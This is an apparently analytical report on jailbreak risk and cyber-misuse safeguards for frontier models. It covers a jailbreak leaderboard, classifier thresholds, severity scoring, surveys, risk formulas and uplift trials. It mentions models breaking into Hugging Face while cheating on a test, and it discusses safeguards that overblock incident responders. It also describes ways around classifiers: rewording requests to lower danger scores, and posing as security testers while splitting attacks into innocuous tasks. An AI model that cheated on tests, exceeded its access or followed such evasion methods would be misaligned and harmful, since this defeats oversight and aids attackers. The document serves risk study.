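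Closed substitutes differ from each other as well. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four of them in July, combining more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five fields, which included cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

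| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Zero successes in those 1,500 attacks would put the success rate of a single attack below about 0.2% only if the attacks were a random sample of what attackers try. They weren't, since all of them used known techniques, and a determined attacker may invent a new one. FAR.AI's threshold also leaves out narrow jailbreaks, so a technique like Amazon's, which unblocked one kind of task, would have counted as a failed attack. The zero for Fable 5 is therefore consistent with the episode in June. FAR.AI does pre-release testing for many of the developers it ranks, as its head, Gleave, notes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. That gives it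 a reason to be tactful, though it scored Grok and Gemini harshly.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that overall security depends greatly on the least secure frontier models that users can reach. For premise 1, how well Grok or Gemini can hack also matters, because a model that is mediocre at hacking will still be mediocre after a cheap jailbreak.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models in its comparison had their public safeguards on. If it turned the safeguards off, the results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 show what those models could do but not what users could get from them. The result for Kimi K2.7 largely fills this gap, because Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Kimi as open-source. A single downloadable model that finds the flaws and writes the exploit puts both abilities within an attacker's reach.

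### How Anthropic's classifiers draw the line

Whether Fable 5's latent abilities stay out of reach depends mostly on its classifiers. In its June account, Anthropic sorts requests into benign ones, ambiguous ones that could serve defence or attack, and harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. The classifiers block the harmful and ambiguous requests and, as a safety margin, some that are probably benign. In July Anthropic replaced this with four categories, which look like this for the print shop:

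| Category | Example | What Anthropic wants Fable 5 to do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Add a length check to a caption routine with a known flaw | Allow it |
| Low-risk dual use | Find the missing check, if other models can find it too | Often allow it, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| High-risk dual use | Turn the crash into a takeover, or find a flaw that other public models miss | Block it |
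| Prohibited | Write ransomware that locks the shop's customer files | Block it |

Suppose a classifier rates each request for danger from 0 to 100, giving a routine search for flaws 60 and a request for an exploit chain 95. Someone then finds a way of wording requests that lowers every rating by 40 points, to 20 and 55. If the developer blocks everything above 80, the exploit chain now gets through, whereas with a threshold of 30, only the routine search does. The lower threshold annoys many honest users, but its wider margin means the jailbreak doesn't get the more dangerous request through.

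In Anthropic's terms, the jailbreak in this example is minor under the lower threshold, because it reaches only the safety margin or, at most, ambiguous requests. Anthropic usually rates a narrow jailbreak that unblocks something harmful as low to moderate severity, and it worries most about universal jailbreaks. It classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters most for attacks with many steps. Suppose an attack needs five different kinds of blocked help. One universal jailbreak would cover all five, but an attacker using narrow jailbreaks would need one for each. If the attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one and the searches are independent, the chance of finding all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

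The scheme is weakest at separating low-risk from high-risk searches for flaws, because nobody knows when a request arrives how hard the flaw will be to find. The request "Check this photo server" is the same whether the server has a missing length check or a flaw that experts have missed for 27 years. The classifiers also check outputs, so they could stop Fable 5 as it began to describe an unusually subtle flaw. But a small classifier would then have to recognise from the description that other models would have missed the flaw. Anthropic has given no figures on how often its classifiers get this right.

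### What a harmless demonstration proves

Anthropic's conclusion that the Amazon technique was minor combines the claim that its results were ordinary with the claim that it could not have produced extraordinary ones. Anthropic's tests of other models support the first claim but provide almost no evidence about the second.

The technique may have given access only to easy flaw-finding, or it may have given access to the underlying model's full ability to find flaws. Fable 5 would have found the easy flaws in Amazon's test either way, so the result gives no reason to favour one possibility over the other. An official who put the chance of full access at 20% before seeing the report should still have put it at 20% afterwards. The objection about the bear that left its cage and ate only flowers is right on this point.

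Anthropic replies that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That is probably an accurate description of the report, but the objection is about what the report did not contain. Anthropic could answer it better by pointing to its design. If the margin works as intended, a technique that gets a mildly suspicious request through will usually fail on a dangerous one. Testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests that the margin does work. FAR.AI's result also suggests this, although FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added the new classifier.

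Some evidence points the other way. The demonstration exploit shows that the technique reached past the margin, at least by type of task. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says US officials received reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model within days of its release. If they used other techniques, the safeguards had more than one gap.

The risk also depends on which ability is extraordinary. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, relies on this in arguing that nothing went wrong in June. He says an attacker who still has to build the exploit by hand gets no meaningful advantage over someone using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. That holds for flaws those models can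 find. If the technique also revealed flaws they miss, a skilled attacker would gain a great deal, because skilled attackers already know how to build exploits but are short of new flaws to use.

Mowshowitz's proposed experiment would test this using unpatched flaws that only Mythos had managed to exploit. Nobody seems to have published a result. Anthropic's June tests aren't a substitute, since they used the easy flaws from the report. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, but a judgement that they are strong doesn't show how well people did at finding hard flaws.

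The experiment would need a few additions to be convincing:

- **Mythos 5 as a control.** If the bypassed Fable 5 finds nothing, that means little unless Mythos 5 finds the flaws with the same time, tools and budget.
- **Fresh runs for the public models.** Choosing flaws that GPT-5.5 missed once will include some that it missed through bad luck, which makes it look worse than it is.
- **Enough flaws.** If the bypassed model found none of 10 hard flaws, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. With none of 30, the limit falls to about 10%.
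- **The old safeguards.** Anthropic's new classifier blocks nearly all uses of the technique, so only Anthropic, or someone it supplies with the June version, can now run the test as proposed.

Testing on unpatched software also carries a risk, because a successful run produces an exploit that attackers could use. Testers could reduce that risk by involving the software's maintainers from the start, or by using flaws that maintainers fixed after the models' training ended.

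### Scoring the Amazon finding

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argued in June that the real question is how severe a breach is and how fast countermeasures take effect. Developers and officials had no common scale for severity. Anthropic proposed one with four criteria at the end of June and filled in the details in July:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Outputs that an expert has to sort or correct lower the score.
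- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work gets zero.

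Assessors add up the scores to reach a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

On the public evidence, a reasonable scoring of Amazon's finding would be:

| Criterion | What is known | Likely score | What is unknown |
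|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Anthropic says weaker models produced the same results | Zero for the results shown | Whether the technique reaches flaws that other models miss |
| Breadth | It worked on several known and planted flaws, and one test produced exploit code | Low, but above zero | Whether it works for other kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The prompting took little skill, but Moussouris describes several manual steps afterwards | Middling | How many attempts failed |
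| Discoverability | Other companies reportedly got past the safeguards within days, and the press soon described Amazon's technique | Uncertain on 12 June, full marks within a week | Whether the other companies found the same technique |

The finding is therefore CJS-0 under Anthropic's own rules. The other three rows would matter only if the technique gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, and nobody has tested whether it does. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

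The scale thus includes the "available elsewhere" defence. Accepting premise 1 for a given jailbreak settles its score, so anyone who rejects the premise will dispute the score too. The scale is still useful because both sides must state which results they are comparing and with which tools, but it doesn't replace a matched comparison.

The July draft lets assessors raise the final level but never lower it. One ground for raising it is that a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that would take a long time to patch. Moussouris defended Fable 5 by arguing that the behaviour can't meaningfully be fixed, but under the draft an official could cite that argument as a reason to rate the finding more severely.

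The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since released a later version. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which keeps the same four criteria under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Capability gain again limits the total. A capability gain score of 0 means no improvement on existing tools, and a 3 means the attacker gets roughly what the model could do without safeguards. The results shown in the report on the Amazon technique would score 0 on this criterion, while the administration feared a capability gain that would score 3.

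The Forum adds that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, but is left to a platform's ordinary policies and standard security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Both versions measure capability gain from a baseline that careless developers raise. If an attacker can find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, everything Grok can do belongs in the baseline, and a jailbreak of another model that gives access to the same capabilities scores zero. That score correctly estimates what one more jailbreak adds. But if two developers' models are equally easy to jailbreak, each developer can cite the other's model as the baseline, and every jailbreak of either model scores zero even though fixing both would make attacks harder. Developers also have considerable influence over the scores, since Gleave reports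 that labs contest the severity of outside researchers' findings, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

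## Checking what professional use proves

Anthropic's second premise was that people who defend computer systems use the disputed ability every day. Evidence for this has to cover the same kind of work as Amazon's tests, which involved finding flaws, repairing them and producing a demonstration exploit. It also has to come from models the public can use, because results that only vetted specialists could achieve would be an argument for vetting.

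### How many professionals use AI, and for which tasks

Survey estimates of AI use in security vary widely, depending mostly on whom the survey asked. In the 2025 workforce study from ISC2 (2026), which certifies security professionals, 28% of respondents' organisations had built AI tools into their security operations, and another 19% were testing them. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 82% of more than 2,000 hackers said they use AI. Bugcrowd surveyed hackers on its own platform, who earn money by reporting flaws to its customers, so it has a commercial reason to present them as well equipped.

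Its rival HackerOne reported in 2025 that 70% of the researchers it surveyed use AI tools. But KIOS described a HackerOne survey from that summer in which nearly 60% were using AI, learning it or learning to audit it. The second figure is lower even though it also counts learners, so the two must come from different questions or different people.

In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 78% of organisations actively use AI for cybersecurity, up from 50% a year earlier. All 536 respondents said their organisations were using AI or planning to, so 78% is too high for the profession as a whole. SANS Institute (2026), the training company behind the survey, lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and XBOW. The two most common tools were Microsoft Copilot, at 53%, and ChatGPT, at 42%. Both are general-purpose products that anyone can buy, which fits Anthropic's description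 of everyday use.

The tasks fit it less well. Respondents most often used generative AI to analyse logs (56%), explain threats (51%) and write code (50%), none of which is a search for flaws. Bromiley also found that 61% use AI in red teaming, where staff attack their own organisation to test its defences, but the benefit they cited most often was help writing up what to repair.

*AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey by the testing company Pentest-Tools.com, separates the stages better. Of the 158 people surveyed, all of whom use AI to look for or check vulnerabilities, 74.1% use it for scanning and discovery and 69% for writing reports, but only 36.7% use it to exploit flaws or chain them into an attack. The sample is small and the company sells testing tools, but these facts probably don't explain the 37-point gap between discovery and exploitation. The survey attributes the lower use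 in exploitation to the risk of breaking a customer's live system, whereas a mistake in a report is easy to catch.

The share of organisations relying entirely on automated AI testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026). The figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration testing and is unrelated to the tool Cobalt Strike discussed below.

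The surveys therefore support Anthropic's premise as it applies to finding flaws, which is most of what Fable 5 did for Amazon. They support it much less strongly for exploit development, a minority practice even among professionals who already use AI.

### What defenders have found with public models

Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, saw AI-written reports go from useless to useful in about a year. In 2025, fewer than one report in 20 described a real security problem, and the project stopped paying for reports in February 2026. It returned to HackerOne's reporting platform in March, and Stenberg (2026) later wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. He told KIOS in April that about one report in ten described a vulnerability and that most of the others described real bugs.

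The reports improved before Anthropic gave anyone outside the company Mythos Preview in April, so the people sending them were almost certainly using public models. Alex Stamos dates the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The improvement is probably the best evidence for the second premise, because the reporters were mostly strangers with ordinary tools, and the person judging their work had spent the previous year complaining about AI.

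Stenberg's team also scans its own code. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) credits the AI products AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security with prompting between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities.

In May someone with access to Mythos scanned cURL for Stenberg, and the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the cURL team accepted one, of low severity, and classed three as false positives and one as an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. He also acknowledged that earlier tools had the advantage of reaching the code first, when the easy bugs were still there. That advantage can't explain the six more vulnerabilities that Fort says AISLE found when it scanned the code again after the Mythos flaw was fixed. AISLE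 had been working on cURL since mid-2025, which may have helped.

AISLE's best-documented work is on the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE researchers with finding all 12 flaws it lists for 27 January 2026, one of them jointly with someone outside AISLE. OpenSSL rated one flaw high, one moderate and ten low. The high-severity flaw is the same kind of mistake as the print shop's caption bug. AISLE staff wrote or co-wrote five of the 12 fixes.

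Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, counts 20 flaws over three releases and says that AISLE's system generated the accepted fixes for ten of them. AISLE sells that system, but OpenSSL's own records confirm the January results. The evidence that AISLE used public models is weaker. Fort says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company uses "widely available models", and the dates support him, because the January flaws became public more than two months before Mythos Preview did. Still, an ordinary security team that buys the same models doesn't get AISLE's software or its specialists.

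There is no doubt about which model was used on Firefox. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Anthropic's own researchers ran the search, so the result shows what experts can do with a public model, not what most users achieve.

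### What they have found with restricted models

The largest numbers come from GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gives only to approved customers. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The Indian Express reports that 588 of the kernel flaws were previously unknown, and that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches.

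These results show that a restricted model helps vetted defenders, which nobody in the June dispute denied, so they are the wrong evidence for defending a public model. They may even weaken the first premise, that public models can do the same thing. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said the browser had already been through several generations of frontier models before GPT-6 Cyber found new high-severity flaws in it. The public GPT-6 Astra might have found many of the same flaws, but only a matched search of the same code could show that.

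Maintainers can use the kernel exploits to see which flaws are urgent, but a criminal who already has limited access to an unpatched Linux machine could also use them to try to take full control of it.

### What Metasploit and Cobalt Strike show

Security professionals relied on dual-use tools long before language models. Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made exploits, with software for launching them. It comes with Kali Linux, an operating system designed for penetration testers. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that lets a testing team control the machines it has broken into, as a real intruder would.

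Criminals use both Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. The security company Recorded Future looked for servers that intruders use to control hacked computers and found that the two tools accounted for about a quarter of those it detected in 2020. Some of those servers may have belonged to legitimate testers. An operation that Europol supported in June 2024 provides clearer evidence of criminal use. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses associated with criminal use of Cobalt Strike, and service providers took down 593 of them.

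So routine professional use shows that an ability is common and valuable, but not that it is harmless. The second premise can be true of a tool that ransomware gangs also depend on. People have misused Claude too, and Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

Supporters of open access reply that withholding such tools mostly hurts people who obey the rules. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media after the June order that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." Cobalt Strike's history gives this some support. Its maker, Fortra, vets buyers, so an honest tester who fails the check goes without the tool, but criminals get around the vetting by using pirated copies.

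The comparison works less well for a model like Fable 5. A pirated copy of Cobalt Strike runs on the criminal's own computer, whereas Fable 5 runs on servers Anthropic controls. A criminal needs an account, which Anthropic can close, and a jailbreak, which it can try to block. Open-weight models are much more like pirated software. Enforcement can also partly work after copies have spread. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years.

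Metasploit also differs from a model because most of its exploits target flaws that already have a patch, so a defender who learns of a new exploit can usually install the patch. A model that finds a zero-day gives an attacker a flaw that has no patch.

Capdevielle's argument also assumes that adversaries already have frontier models or slightly older ones that are almost as powerful. This assumption is close to the first premise, so the argument can't replace a comparison between models. Some restrictions also make little difference to most defenders. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, criticised the open letter against the controls partly because lifting them would still leave most defenders without access to Mythos. His objection doesn't apply to Fable 5, which anyone could use before the order.

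### What blocking costs defenders

Even while Fable 5 was on sale, its safety margin kept security specialists from getting routine work done. Even the open letter's signatories, who wanted the model back, called its protections "aggressive". Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the problem, but defenders who need the stronger model still can't use it for those requests.

The clearest case of harm from blocking involves other models and comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI later said its models broke in while trying to cheat on a test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through and wanted a model to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

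The responders first tried frontier models online. The work meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Such requests look much the same to a classifier that checks only the text, whether an attacker or a victim sends them. The responders then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in-house.

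Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't name the American model that failed it, so the case doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards in particular caused harm. The responders lost some time, though the company doesn't say how much, and they had a good substitute in GLM-5.2. A victim without the hardware or skill to run it would have been worse off. Hugging Face itself says that its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

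Safeguards against hacking had blocked the responders from an ordinary task, since log analysis was the most common use of generative AI in the SANS survey. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no frontier provider offered legitimate responders a verified way round the guardrails. OpenAI introduced something close to this in August, though it helps only companies that get approval before they are attacked. Infosecurity Magazine reports that approved members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme can use GPT-5.6 Sol for incident response without the outer layer of screening.

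### The cost of checking what AI finds

Defenders also have to deal with AI's mistakes. In ISC2's 2026 survey of 856 professionals who use AI, 63% said they now spend more time reviewing and validating its output. Bromiley found that about two thirds of practitioners had followed AI guidance in the wrong direction at least once in the past year.

One respondent to *AI pentesting in 2026* described a tool that produced 300 findings. The respondent spent two days checking them and threw out 250 that were duplicates, unexploitable or made up. The respondent had bought the tool to save time but ended up doing more manual work than before, though the 50 usable findings might still have been worth two days' work if they mattered. Only 20.3% of those surveyed had a way to handle more than 500 AI-generated candidate findings from one job, and 29.7% said that many would be unmanageable.

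Better reports don't remove this burden, because a report of a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a false one. Someone at cURL has to verify each claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find when the bug first appeared and publish an advisory. By late May 2026 the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg, who typically works 50 hours a week on cURL, was spending almost all his days on these reports. He was working more than he had before, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

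The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited. The work came back afterwards, and in October cURL was preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities in one release. It brought the release forward by a few weeks because one was high-severity.

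### When fixing is slower than finding

Suppose AI helps outsiders report ten real flaws a month in the print shop's photo program, and its maintainers can fix four. After six months they have a list of 36 unfixed flaws. The list would do little harm if it stayed secret and nobody else could find the flaws, but an attacker with a similar tool could find the same ones.

OpenSSL's April release suggests that this kind of overlap is common. Fort reports that AISLE found five of the seven flaws fixed in that release, and that other teams independently reported three of those five. AISLE reported one of those three on 6 January, 63 days before an Anthropic researcher did. More people look for flaws in OpenSSL than in most software, so the overlap elsewhere may be smaller. Where the overlap is large, fixing a known flaw is worth more and leaving it unfixed is riskier, because an attacker would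 probably find it too.

AI can also help with repairs. AISLE wrote half the fixes for the flaws it found in OpenSSL, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools meant to automate the whole patching process. But Stenberg told KIOS that AI was not as good at fixing flaws as at finding them, and maintainers still have to agree that a problem exists and that the patch is sound.

Even a finished patch may not reach the machines that need it. Stenberg describes a meeting with a very large American power infrastructure company, whose vulnerability scanner had flagged an old copy of cURL's library in a Windows system folder. The company asked the cURL team to update it, but the team couldn't. Thousands of Windows programs include their own copy of the library, and only whoever built that copy could replace it safely. The wrong version would probably crash the program that relied on it. Stenberg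 advised the company to find out which program was using the file.

Finding flaws in such places is getting easier. Rob T. Lee of Dragos, an industrial security company, told Help Net Security that, in a test, a frontier model explored a mock power plant with almost no instructions. It found two zero-days in software that manages data for protective relays, which cut the current when a power line has a fault. If those flaws exist in working plants, someone has to write patches, and each operator then has to find every affected machine and choose a safe time to switch it off. An attacker who finds the same flaws can use them until the machines are patched.

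## Estimating what attackers gain

An unpatched machine causes its owner no harm until someone attacks it, and a restricted model adds to that harm only if the attacker could not have done as well without it. Benchmark scores can't measure the added harm, because it also depends on how many people attack, what they steal and what was stopping them before.

### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and colleagues proposed their six-step method in 2024, during an argument about open-weight models. Some researchers had shown that such models could give out dangerous information, while others pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. The method asks an analyst to:

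1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the harm they do without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds harm despite those defences.
5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete.

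Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws. They concluded that open models added little risk, because attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the conclusion is out of date, but readers who reject it can identify which assumption they dispute.

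The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of open models this way. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations don't even take the first step of systematically listing the ways people could misuse their systems.

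A comparison made on release day also goes out of date when users can modify the model. The 2026 framework gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its weak protections. Users could weaken those protections even more by training the model further.

### A formula with invented numbers

The six steps don't produce a number, but a simple formula can:

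*Added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline) × loss per success*

Suppose criminal groups try to break into companies 2,000 times a year. They succeed 5% of the time with the tools they already have, and would succeed 6% of the time with the restricted model. Each success costs the victim $200,000.

- Harm without the model: 2,000 × 5% × $200,000 = $20 million a year
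- Added harm: 2,000 × (6% − 5%) × $200,000 = $4 million a year

If an equally good open-weight model arrives after five months, the groups will reach 6% from then on with or without the restricted model. The restricted model then adds about $1.7 million in harm, all in the first five months of the year.

This leaves out attacks that nobody would have tried without the model. If the model prompts 300 extra attempts a year, and 6% of those succeed, they add 300 × 6% × $200,000 = $3.6 million in damage. This 15% rise in attempts does nearly as much damage as the higher success rate, and no benchmark measures that rise.

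The formula should also subtract what defenders gain from the model beyond what they could do with the baseline tools. If they use it to prevent 15 successful attacks a year, that saves $3 million, and the net harm is $4 million + $3.6 million − $3 million = $4.6 million.

Attackers may gain more than defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the most powerful AI abilities are becoming expensive to run, and that defenders may not be able to afford them for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can pick one part. Carlini and colleagues spent about $20,000 on OpenBSD. For roughly that much, an attacker can search one program thoroughly, but a company that runs 500 programs would need $10 million to search them all. Companies that use the same software can share this cost, though, because one fix by the maintainer protects every user who installs it.

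The result is very sensitive to small errors. If the success rate with the model is really 5.5%, the first $4 million becomes $2 million, and nobody knows real success rates to within half a percentage point. The formula is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it. For example, if two people disagree only about the number of extra attempts, they know to investigate that number.

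*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, "$4 million a year" is therefore better than "20% more harm".

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill in real numbers. It models nine attack scenarios and estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. For one ransomware scenario, nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates for all nine scenarios in the roles of five invented experts.

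Compared with a world without AI, the best models of 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and none dominated. But in the ransomware scenario, human experts sometimes estimated an increase more than ten times as large as simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. Their baseline excludes AI, so their results can't show what a restricted model adds for someone who already has a public one.

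### Which bottleneck the model removes

An attack usually fails if any step fails, so Murray and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps, but only a 10% chance of completing the fifth, building the exploit.

- Now: 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 6.6%
- If a model raises one of the easy steps to 99%: 0.9³ × 0.99 × 0.1 = 7.2%
- If a model raises exploit building to 50%: 0.9⁴ × 0.5 = 32.8%

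A model therefore helps most at the step where the attacker is weakest, which differs between attackers. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects people with basic technical knowledge to carry out attacks they couldn't manage before. He expects criminal groups to increase the scale and speed of what they already do, with lower overheads. States already have skilled staff, and he thinks they will use AI to work faster and perhaps to develop new ways to break into systems.

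Invented figures for the three kinds of attacker show why it is worth estimating them separately:

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Success rate, baseline to model | Extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5,000 | 0.5% to 1% | 5,000 | $20,000 | $1.5 million |
| Criminal groups | 2,000 | 5% to 6% | 300 | $200,000 | $7.6 million |
| States | 20 | 40% to 45% | 0 | $10 million | $10 million |

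The novices double both their attempts and their success rate, yet they add the least harm. The states carry out one more successful attack a year, and it accounts for over half of the total added harm. The estimate of that harm is also the least reliable, because it is hard to put a dollar value on stolen diplomatic mail. If each successful state attack cost victims $1 million, the states would add less harm than the novices.

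Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that shortages of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them have historically limited attackers. Mythos Preview's clearest lead over public models in the spring was in building exploits, so it would mainly have eased the shortage of exploits. Groups that have working exploits but too few skilled operators would have gained less from it, especially if public models could already do much of the operators' work.

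### Controlled studies of uplift

The best experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people three multi-stage simulated attacks to complete. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

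For complete attacks, the effects were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but those differences could also be due to chance.

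The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If novices made up about half the participants, each group had roughly 40, and the margin of error on the difference between them would be around 20 points either way. The true effect behind an 18-point gain could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, perhaps because it taught them the basics or encouraged them to continue. Refusals held some people back. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times.

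A large competition gave the opposite result for beginners. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted 36 challenges. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. However, teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in other ways. The organiser, Hack The Box, also sells security training. The RAND trial is better evidence of how AI affects beginners, though it tested older ways of using AI.

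RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), shows how quickly such results go out of date. The researchers gave the same challenges to two public models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model run commands by itself. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung. In the earlier trial, people had up to eight hours and a chatbot's help, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

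The follow-up had no human participants, so it doesn't measure how many novices would succeed. In at least one case, a model built on what another model had already done to the target, which made the task easier. Nobody was defending the systems either. Still, a novice attacking a neglected machine now has a very cheap public substitute for a restricted model, so premise 1 looks close to true for that attacker.

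None of these studies measures the uplift that matters most for the Fable 5 dispute, which is how much more attackers can do with a restricted model than with a public one. In the RAND trial, people with AI competed against people without it, but real attackers who can't get a restricted model will use a public one. Nobody seems to have published a trial that gives one group Mythos 5 and another GPT-5.5, preferably with experienced attackers in both groups and people defending the targets.

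### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers broke into a handful of the targets.

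Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

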